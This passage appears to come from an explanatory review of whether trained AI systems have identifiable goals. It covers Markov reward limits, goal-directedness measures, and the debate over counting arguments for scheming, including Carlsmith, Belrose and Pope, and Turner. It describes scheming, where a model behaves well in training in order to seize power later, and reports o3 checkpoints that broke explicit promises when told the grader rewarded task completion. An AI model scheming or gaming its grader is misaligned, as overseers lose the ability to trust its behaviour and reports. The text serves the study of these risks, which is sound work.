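A system can also have a clear task that the usual kind of reward function cannot express. Most work on reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks these rewards can express. In one version, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward function expresses the task if every acceptable policy has a higher value from the starting state than every unacceptable one. They proved that for some environments and some sets of policies, no Markov reward does this.

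A small example is enough to prove it. A system alternates between a left state and a right state, whatever it does, and chooses action 1 or action 2 in each. Taking the same action in both states is acceptable, and taking different actions is not. (A publisher who accepts British or American spelling but not a mixture has this kind of preference.) Let $a$ be the action in the left state and $b$ the action in the right state. If the system starts on the left and the discount is $\gamma$, the value of its policy is

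$$V(a,b) = r_L(a) + \gamma r_R(b) + \gamma^2 r_L(a) + \gamma^3 r_R(b) + \dots = f(a) + g(b),$$

where $f(a) = r_L(a)/(1-\gamma^2)$ and $g(b) = \gamma r_R(b)/(1-\gamma^2)$. The task imposes two requirements:

- $V(1,1) > V(1,2)$, so $g(1) > g(2)$.
- $V(2,2) > V(2,1)$, so $g(2) > g(1)$.

These requirements contradict each other, so no combination of rewards and discount can satisfy them. Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of this case, in which only different actions are acceptable. They also describe a robot on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

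*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains exactly which tasks a Markov reward can express when a task is a set of optimal policies. Such a reward in effect specifies which actions are permitted in each state, and a policy is optimal if it always chooses permitted actions. A Markov reward can't express "do the same in both states", because the actions permitted in one state would have to depend on the action chosen in the other. Nor can it make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if all three actions are permitted, always playing rock is optimal too.

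Abel and colleagues also tested randomly chosen sets of policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. An environment with only one state has no inexpressible sets, because a reward of 1 for each acceptable action expresses any set.

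Every trained network's behaviour fits some reward. A network follows one policy, and if that policy is deterministic, it is optimal under a reward of 1 for each action it takes and 0 for every other action. For example, a network that always takes action 1 in the two-state case perfectly fits the goal "take action 1".

Predictions based on that goal can be wrong. Suppose action 1 becomes unavailable in the right state. A system whose goal is to take action 1 will still take it in the left state and switch to action 2 in the right, while a system whose goal is consistency will take action 2 in both. An observer who considers only Markov rewards defined on the two original states has excluded the consistency goal, and will not find it however much data they collect.

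### What a reward takes for granted

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what preferences must be like for a reward to capture them. They start with preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. Four of their axioms come from the classical theory of expected utility by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

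- Completeness: for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ is at least as good as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

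Preferences that satisfy these four conditions have a utility function $u$ over histories. This utility function can be turned into a reward by defining the reward for step $t$ after history $h$ as the change in utility, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. This reward may depend on the entire history, so computing it may require a perfect memory.

A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires that

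$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

for every step $t$ and any two futures $A$ and $B$, with $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two futures can shrink the difference between them or remove it, but cannot reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward (with a discount that may vary from step to step) exists if and only if all five axioms hold. The two-state task breaks the fifth. After action 1 on the left, action 1 is better on the right, and after action 2 on the left, it is worse.

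Other ordinary-sounding goals break other axioms. "Maximise profit, provided that expected emissions stay under a limit" can violate the independence axiom, because a profitable option that exceeds the limit on its own may become permissible when mixed with a very clean one. Gradient descent does not enforce any of the axioms, so researchers have to measure whether a network's choices satisfy them.

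Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, review both sets of results and compare goals to language. In this comparison, a reward function is a piece of syntax, and its meaning is the preference among policies that it expresses. Two different reward functions can have the same meaning, as two sentences can, and a given goal language cannot express every meaning. Abel and Ho list several languages that are more expressive than Markov reward, including temporal logic, which can state requirements on the order of events, and programs that compute a reward from what has happened.

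The two-state task is easy to express in a richer language, either by giving a reward of 1 whenever the current action matches the previous one or by adding the previous action to the description of the state. Using several rewards at once can also help. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that a reward with several components can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. The limits of Markov reward are therefore a better reason to check which goals a formal model can represent, before trusting its result about which goal fits, than to think that a network has no objective. But a richer language also contains more goals that fit the same behaviour, and if the language is rich enough, it contains a goal to fit any given behaviour.

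### A utility function for anything

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its behaviour perfectly maximises a utility function that returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does in each situation. The same trick works for any deterministic policy $\pi$:

$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ takes there,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

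This function can't be used to predict what the system will do, because writing down its value for a new situation requires already knowing what the system does there. Each of the eight policies in the corridor maximises its own function of this kind, even the ones that shuttle back and forth.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this observation against the idea that a sufficiently rational AI must be goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument from two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherent preferences and goal-directed behaviour. Grace likewise argues that pressure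 towards coherence still pushes systems towards pursuing goals. Neither reply makes it informative to say that a network "has a utility function", because this is true of everything unless one restricts which functions count.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) restricts what a utility function may depend on. For example, it might depend on whether a mouse gets some cheese, but not on the mouse's movements. This approach comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. A reductionist can accept this, since an "as if" goal can predict behaviour without any corresponding function inside the system.

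In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese on the left or the right, and it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. To measure how goal-directed this is, they consider imperfect cheese-seekers of every level of competence, each as random as its success rate allows, and find the one that best predicts the mouse. The score is the average log-probability which that model gives to the mouse's actual moves, minus the score for guessing at random:

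$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores the same because the measure ignores the direction of the preference, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues point out that when the target is the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so they advise against measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it outputs.

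A high score for an "as if" goal applies only to the situations where someone measured it. Goals that lead to the same behavior there, like the two in the corridor, can only be told apart by changing the situation. Abel and Ho describe the equivalent test for animals, in which experimenters move the water in a maze. A rat seems to have been pursuing water if it soon stops going to the old location, and following a habit if it keeps going there.

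### Is there an objective measure of goals?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a network's internals. Their first example is a grid without cheese, where no strategy for getting cheese is better than any other, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from seeking cheese. They conclude that on the behavioural definition, any agent is goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

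The measure does not have this consequence. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any utility function it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the proof, but object that 0 is then also the highest score any behaviour can get, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. All behaviours do score the same, but that score is the bottom of the scale. Without cheese, the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese makes no prediction about where it will go, so it scores 0, though the mouse may still want cheese. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and warn that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

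In a variant, Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole that the mouse reaches whichever way it goes. They suggest that the result depends on how one formalises the mouse's influence. But if both moves lead to equally good outcomes, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy with that utility chooses moves uniformly at random, so the score is again 0.

Their objection about granularity is much harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it may want to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. A tennis player who wins may have wanted to win, or to win by a certain margin. In general, adding a condition to a goal produces a slightly different goal, and the same behaviour may fit both.

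This problem arose in an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues. They widened the target region in a small grid from one square to four and computed the best policy each time. The policy's score for the true reward fell as the target grew, because doing well became easier and so was weaker evidence of a goal. When they searched for the best-fitting utility function instead, the score stayed high. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares fitted it better than the reward it was optimal for.

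Experiments can resolve some of these ambiguities. One can replace the cheese with a fresh piece, or block the nearest target squares and see whether the system goes to the others. But there is always another condition to add, so no finite series of experiments will single out one goal from all possible descriptions.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a network may not reveal its goal, because different internal mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour and may share no common sign. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, then trained a second set of classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals are not directly encoded in weights, but the failure of a few classifiers is weak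 evidence for that, as they partly concede. A network's weights determine its outputs, so wherever the two tasks call for different outputs, the weights must contain the difference in some form.

Other researchers have had more success with activations, the numbers a network computes while it is working. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigate grids towards a goal square. They trained probes, which are small networks that try to read information out of the model's activations. The probes recovered a blurry map of the grid, and their best guess at the goal's position was on average less than two squares off. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal according to its decoded map. When the model made a move that was wrong on the real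 grid, the move was right on the decoded map 57.9% of the time, which suggests that many errors came from a mistaken picture of the grid. (Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four moves and often two of them lead towards the goal.)

The probes also recovered short plans. Just before the model acted, the best probe predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model had reasoned about the problem, a probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

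None of this shows that the model has an objective function. The prompt marked the goal square, so a model that only kept track of the prompt would also represent that square's location. Arghal and colleagues also did not establish that the model uses the information the probes decoded. When they altered activations at a single layer in the places they had probed, the model's choices did not change. Its choices changed only when they altered all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text.

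Arghal and colleagues' behavioural tests also give reductionists some support. When a key was useful for opening a door, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. "Reach the goal square" summarises the model's behaviour well, since it still succeeded 98.9% of the time, but a learned habit explains the errors better.

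Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion follows if an objective measure has to reveal a system's one true goal without any choice of variables, environment or goal language. The granularity problem rules out such a measure, at least if it is based on behaviour. But researchers who agree on the mouse's options, the possible outcomes and the setting will calculate the same 0.19, just as observers who agree on a frame of reference will agree on an object's speed, so the dependence on these choices doesn't make the results a matter of opinion. Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to accept such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state the assumptions prominently and use the measures only where appropriate.

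Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study AI systems in realistic simulations with many agents, partly because existing measures become intractable once agents start reasoning about one another. Simulation removes the need to define a goal, but its results must still hold in situations that nobody simulated. They acknowledge a version of this difficulty when they note that people will keep finding new uses for AI agents, which a simulation would have to cover in advance.

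## The case that the training process decides which goal is learned

Suppose that a trained network has a goal, and that many different goals fit its behaviour in training. Most of these are not what the developers wanted. Critics accept that many goals fit but argue that this does not show the network probably has a wrong one, because the training process may strongly favour some of those goals over others.

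### From "may" to "probably"

A current example of the disputed step is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A page there on why an AI might pursue something its developers did not train it to pursue begins its answer, "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." An AI that learns to paint a barn red might end up with a preference for smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. Any of these would get the barn painted, but they could lead to very different behaviour if the AI became much smarter.

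To turn this into a probability, let $F$ be the set of goals that fit the training data, $W$ the wrong goals among them, and $w(g)$ a measure of how readily training produces goal $g$. Then

$$P(\text{wrong goal}) = \frac{\sum_{g \in W} w(g)}{\sum_{g \in F} w(g)}.$$

A theorem about ambiguous environments shows that $W$ is not empty, but it does not constrain the weights $w(g)$. The simplest counting argument assumes that all the weights are equal, so the probability of learning a wrong goal is the number of wrong goals that fit divided by the total number that fit. Inductive bias is whatever makes the real weights unequal, including the network's architecture, its starting parameters and the training method.

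The corridor shows how much the weighting of policies matters. Four of the eight policies that fit the training data shuttle forever when the coin moves, so if all eight were weighted equally, a trained network would have a 50% chance of shuttling. But the CoinRun networks, which faced a much harder version of the same task, generally ran competently to the end of the level.

### Counting schemers

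The best-known counting argument is about scheming, which means performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith imagines a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins within an episode, which is roughly the period over which training pushes it to do well. The model might collect coins because it wants coins, because it wants gold things and every gold thing in training is a coin, or because it wants the reward itself. Or it might be a schemer that wants to maximise paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, and collects coins because good behaviour now will help it gain power.

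According to the "strict" counting argument, non-schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a very wide range of long-term goals could motivate scheming. More schemers than non-schemers would therefore score highly, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. This assumes that scheming is a good strategy for most long-term goals. Carlsmith isn't sure that it is, since training might keep changing the model's goal anyway, or the model might never get a good opportunity to take power.

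Carlsmith doesn't endorse the strict version either. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants is a poor guide to where he ate. Training might likewise favor one class of model over another, and even an enormous numerical advantage could be easy to overcome. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of goals still available, 100 steps are enough to cancel the advantage, and a large training run has far more.

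However, another 100 steps of training will not select against schemers if they earn the same reward as non-schemers and nothing else about training favours either. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning schemers have to do may lead training to favour non-schemers. A schemer has to work out why good behaviour serves its long-term goal and keep checking for a chance to defect, while a non-schemer can use that time and capacity for the task.

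Carlsmith is persuaded instead by the "hazy" argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still get high reward, so without further reason to think training won't produce one, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still matters here, since Carlsmith would not give the same weight to the idea that a model behaves well because it wants the lab's staff to get raises. But the hazy argument doesn't assign equal probability to every goal, and Carlsmith calls it "unprincipled and informal". Carlsmith's overall gut estimate is about a 25% chance of scheming for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human, understands its own situation and comes from standard training methods.

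### The same argument applied to overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a question that experiments have already answered. A network overfits if it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs, so there are more ways to overfit. By this reasoning, we should expect training to produce networks that overfit.

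Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are $10{,}000^2$, or 100 million, possible problems, and 19,999 possible answers to each. The number of ways to assign answers to problems is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.10 \times 10^{430{,}100{,}828}.$$

About $2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit all 992 training problems perfectly. A function picked at random from this set would get a new problem right only once in 19,999 attempts. So few of these functions get more than half of the new problems right that the software Belrose and Pope used rounded their share to zero. Networks trained on this task still generalise to new problems.

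The count also wrongly predicts that wider networks generalise worse, since they can represent more functions, most of which fail on new data. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better, and never worse, when researchers scale the starting weights and learning rate appropriately.

An experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues shows that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly, so an inability to represent such functions can't explain why trained networks generalise. They added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks achieved near-perfect accuracy on the training data but less than 53% on new test data, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that also fitted the training data perfectly but scored 98.5% on the test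 data. The poisoned networks were usually close to the good ones in parameter space, so ordinary training did not end up at the bad solutions even though they were nearby.

This is strong evidence against equal weights, but weaker evidence that training will find the intended goal. The CoinRun network had not overfitted, and "the coin is at the right-hand end" was a real pattern in its training data. A bias towards real patterns does not determine which of two equally real patterns a network will follow when they conflict.

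CoinRun provides some evidence that inductive bias can help developers once the training data distinguish the two goals. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that countless strange rules other than "go to the coin" would also fit the levels with misplaced coins. A random choice among all the rules that fit would almost never produce the intended behaviour, but the networks mostly learned it when only a small share of their training levels had misplaced coins.

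### Different ways of dividing the possibilities

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which tells us to give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on what counts as one possibility. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which involves an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The problem is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

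- Pick the two endpoints at random, and turn the triangle so that one endpoint is at a corner. The chord is longer if the other endpoint lands on the arc between the opposite corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
- Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there. The chord is longer if the point is less than halfway out from the centre. The probability is 1/2.
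- Pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The chord is longer if the midpoint falls inside a circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each method treats some feature of the chord as equally likely to take any value, but the question doesn't specify which feature. To choose one, we have to know how someone draws the chord.

In the corridor, too, the probability of the intended behaviour changes with what we count, while the network stays the same. Two of the eight policies that fit go to the coin after it moves, so counting policies gives 1/4. Counting the two goals "reach the coin" and "reach the right end" gives 1/2. Adding "always travel right" as a third goal reduces this to 1/3, even though it produces the same walk as "reach the right end".

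Belrose and Pope argue that fair dice don't support the principle of indifference, because people design dice to land on each face equally often. If we applied the principle to a die's final angle of rotation instead of its faces, we would expect dice to come to rest on their corners. The philosopher Michael Huemer tries to save the principle by restricting it to variables that explain the others. If goals explain behaviour, this restriction would allow us to count goals but not behaviours, and the parallel with overfitting would no longer refute the counting argument for scheming. Belrose and Pope reject this defence by appealing to goal reductionism, which treats behaviour as more basic than goals.

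*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes the milder view that a counting argument should provide some evidence, but less the further the things it counts are from how systems are really trained. One commenter objects that friendly goals make up a tiny share of almost any space of goals, unless someone deliberately builds them in. The author replies that this is itself a counting argument, about ways to count. Of all DNA sequences that could produce an organism as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny share would give it legs, but evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs.

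The commenter also asks whether the author would take a bet that pays a billion dollars if advanced AI does not kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. Anyone who would take it is relying on at least a rough probability, so rejecting indifference doesn't remove the need to estimate the odds. The author concedes having some implied probabilities.

### Reward as a reinforcer

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner reached a related view by looking at what reward does during training. In 2022, Turner argued that reward is not a target that the network receives and then tries to hit. It strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. This is easiest to see in a policy-gradient method, a common kind of reinforcement learning, which updates the weights $\theta$ by

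$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The gradient points in the direction that makes action $a$ more likely in situation $s$. $A$ measures how much better the action turned out than expected, and $\eta$ is the step size. Reward affects the update only through $A$, which scales the change in the weights and determines whether the action becomes more or less likely.

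Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active at that moment are mostly about recognising and grabbing rubbish, so training strengthens those. If the robot later finds out about the button, it won't necessarily want to press it, because training has not strengthened any computation that aims at the button. Turner adds that selecting for reward also selects for everything that always accompanies reward, so the fact that training selected a system for getting reward is not enough to show that the system wants reward.

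A tiny policy for the corridor shows how this process can favour one goal over another. Let the probability of moving right be

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_c x + w_b)}},$$

where $x$ is positive if the coin is on the right and negative if it is on the left. The weight $w_c$ represents attention to the coin, and $w_b$ represents a plain habit of going right. Both start at zero. In training, the coin is always on the right, and every update changes $w_c$ by exactly $x$ times as much as $w_b$. The size of $x$, which is how strongly the coin shows up in the network's input, therefore decides which weight grows faster. The table compares three versions, each trained until it moves right 99.3% of the time:

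| Size of $x$ | $w_c$ | $w_b$ | $P(\text{right})$ in training | $P(\text{right})$ with the coin on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 99.3% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 99.3% | 4.7% |

All three versions have the same rewards and the same optimal behaviour in training, so the same number of goals would fit each. But when the coin moves, the network trained with the weakest signal keeps going right, while the one trained with the strongest signal goes to the coin. Similarly, in the maze game, giving the dish more input channels made networks more likely to pursue it.

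Turner also criticises counting arguments for counting functions. Gradient descent changes parameters, and many parameter settings can compute the same function, so a count of functions reveals little about what training is likely to find. A better argument would estimate how much of the parameter space leads to scheming, a question related to later theories based on volume. Turner thinks nobody can yet make this estimate for future networks, and concludes that the existing counts provide practically no evidence. The criticism doesn't cover AIs that developers deliberately train to pursue goals autonomously, and Turner doesn't claim it implies that alignment is easy.

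The account of reward applies best to methods that adjust a policy directly, and less well to systems like the game-playing program AlphaZero, which searches ahead for moves that score well. In 2025, Turner added that pretraining could also make the account less accurate for language models. A model pretrained on text about reward may already represent reward when reinforcement learning begins, and training could strengthen those representations.

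Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found evidence of something like this in OpenAI's o3 model. They studied checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) from a run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader (the automated process that scores the model's outputs) rewards completing tasks, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose, in a coding task, between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to finish the work.

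The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also sided with the grader more on average as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some than in others. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over training.

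These results count against any claim that reinforcement learning won't produce models that care about reward, but they fit Turner's description of how reward works. They also show goal ambiguity in a large language model. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developer's intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Something about the training process has to explain why the late checkpoint sided with the grader so much more than the early one did, because the number of goals consistent with good behaviour cannot explain it.

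The test measures how much a model's beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour. It does not show whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to another goal, so the results are evidence of reward-seeking but not specifically of scheming.

### Counts that weight goals by complexity

Defenders of counting arguments object that careful versions never gave all goals equal weight. In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, several argue for counting the ways to specify each goal, which automatically favours simpler goals.

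Suppose a string of 40 bits specifies what a system does. If a rule needs only 10 of those bits, the other 30 can take any values, so $2^{30}$ strings produce that rule. A rule that needs 20 bits has only $2^{20}$ strings, about a thousandth as many. Networks may work similarly, because a simple function leaves more parameters free to vary. Counting this way no longer predicts overfitting, because a short procedure for addition takes far fewer bits than a table of arbitrary answers.

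Wrong goals can still outweigh the intended one if there are enough of them. If the intended goal needs 10 bits and each wrong goal needs 20, ten wrong goals together have about 1% of the intended goal's weight, but 100,000 outweigh it by almost 100 to 1. Whether wrong goals outweigh the intended one therefore depends on how many goals fit and how complex each one is for the network, and nobody has measured either for a large model. One commenter doubts that this should still be called a counting argument, since the result depends mostly on how the goals are weighted.

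Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous, because a goal's description can be short in one language and long in another. If we choose a language that gives short descriptions to likely outcomes, calling a goal simple just means calling it likely, and we can't use our intuitions about simplicity to judge which goals are likely.

Carlsmith gives another reason to doubt that simplicity favours schemers by much. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up about a millionth of the model's capacity, so a model whose goal didn't involve honesty could save at most that much. A schemer would probably save even less, because it has to understand what its trainers want to play along. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs any such saving.

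Carlsmith does not accept, however, that the overfitting parallel settles the matter. The success of ordinary generalisation is evidence against scheming only if one can identify the property that training favours and show that schemers lack it. A schemer differs from a network that has memorised a list of answers, because it has the same goal during and after training, and its good behaviour in training follows from that goal.

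### Arguments that follow the path of training

Some of Carlsmith's arguments for scheming take the training process into account. In one, a model acquires an ambitious long-term goal early in training because pursuing it happens to earn good reward. Later, the model learns that it is in training. It then has a reason to behave well for the sake of that goal, and further training may not remove the goal.

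In another scenario, the model understands its situation but has a goal that earns slightly less than the maximum reward. Gradient descent moves the model towards a nearby goal that earns more. Because so many goals could motivate scheming, one of them may be the nearest. This argument still relies on the number of schemer-like goals, but it does not assume that training picks a goal at random.

Carlsmith raises two problems with this story. First, gradient descent makes small changes that each have to improve performance, and a partly formed scheme may bring no benefit. Second, earlier training has probably already brought the model close to the intended goal. A model that wants round gold things in the current episode may need only a small change to want gold coins in the current episode. To become a schemer, it would have to start caring about what happens after the episode. If its behaviour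 comes from a tangle of heuristics, it would also have to develop the reasoning that connects a distant goal to good behaviour now.

The overfitting parallel does not refute either story, since neither relies on a uniform choice among all the solutions that fit the training data. Both depend instead on how training unfolds. Carlsmith guesses that the path training takes does affect the result, and that scheming is more likely if so. The measured effects of training order bear on that guess.

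### What the criticism reaches

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, far below Carlsmith's 25%. Their objection to the counting argument removes one reason for a high estimate, but a low estimate needs evidence that training disfavours schemers. They briefly offer some. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape.

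This is the right kind of evidence, because it concerns inductive bias, but it is too weak to support such a low number. A language model that reasons in writing can spread a long chain of reasoning over many steps, so the network's depth limits it less. In the o3 experiment, changing what a model believed about its grader was enough to change its behaviour substantially.

This criticism does not refute the theorems, because they do not assign these probabilities. Friedl and colleagues prove only that an indifferent training strategy "may output" an agent with the wrong goal. The poisoned networks are consistent with that result, since they are real examples of systems that fit the training data and fail elsewhere. The criticism applies even less to the theorem about minimax-regret training, which does not assume indifference.

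The criticism does refute the use of such a theorem as evidence that a network will probably have a wrong goal. Supporting that claim requires information about which goals training tends to produce, which experiments can provide. For example, Brown and Young trained agents with more than 100 training pipelines and tested each agent in over 250 new environments.

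## Are trained networks' preferences consistent enough to be one goal?

People who dispute which goal training selects assume that a trained network's choices fit some goal. Suppose a language model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It has no utility function over these three outcomes, because A's utility would have to be both higher and lower than C's, so no amount of data about the model could identify one.

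A network's choices can be inconsistent in three ways, some of which are more serious problems for the formal models than others. First, the network may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. This random variation is compatible with a ranking as long as the network leans the same way on average. Second, its choices may be intransitive, forming a circle like the ones above, which rules out any ranking of those outcomes. Third, it may have a stable ranking in each context, but different rankings in different contexts. The formal models can handle this, but the goal becomes much harder to identify.

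### What a single noisy ranking allows

The Boltzmann-rational agent, which makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, combines random variation with a single ranking. Each outcome has a score $s$, and when the agent chooses between A and B,

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Under this formula odds multiply, so two of the pairwise rates among A, B and C determine the third. If the agent picks A over B 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and B over C 80% of the time, it must pick A over C with odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. The table compares this prediction with four made-up sets of choices:

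| A over B | B over C | A over C, if Boltzmann-rational | A over C, observed | Simplest account that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 94% | One ranking, Boltzmann-rational |
| 60% | 90% | 93% | 75% | One ranking, with a noisier score for A |
| 67% | 67% | 80% | 33% | An equal mixture of three rankings |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 30% | No ranking and no mixture of rankings |

Rates of 60%, 90% and 75% don't fit the formula, but A is still the favourite and C still comes last. Rates of 67%, 67% and 33% form a circle, with A usually chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. A model would produce them if it followed the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time each, even though each ranking is consistent. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in a mixture of rankings those three rates add up to at most 200%. In the last row they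 add up to 230%, so no mixture of rankings can produce them.

### Do models fail the same way twice?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied variation between runs. They wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

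$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average response is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual responses scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

On the coding tasks, error-incoherence is roughly the chance that a new attempt would pass a test that the last attempt failed. Hägele and colleagues recorded which unit tests (automatic checks of the code) each attempt passed. If a model passes a test with probability $q$, its error on that test is $1-q$, its squared bias is $(1-q)^2$ and its variance is $q(1-q)$. Error-incoherence, the variance's share of the error, is therefore $q$. Over many tests, it is the average pass rate, with more weight on tests the model fails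 more often.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Besides coding, the tasks included science and general-knowledge questions and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. On every task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Hard questions can lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same in both. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging many answers to the same question also reduced it, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its actions and try again.

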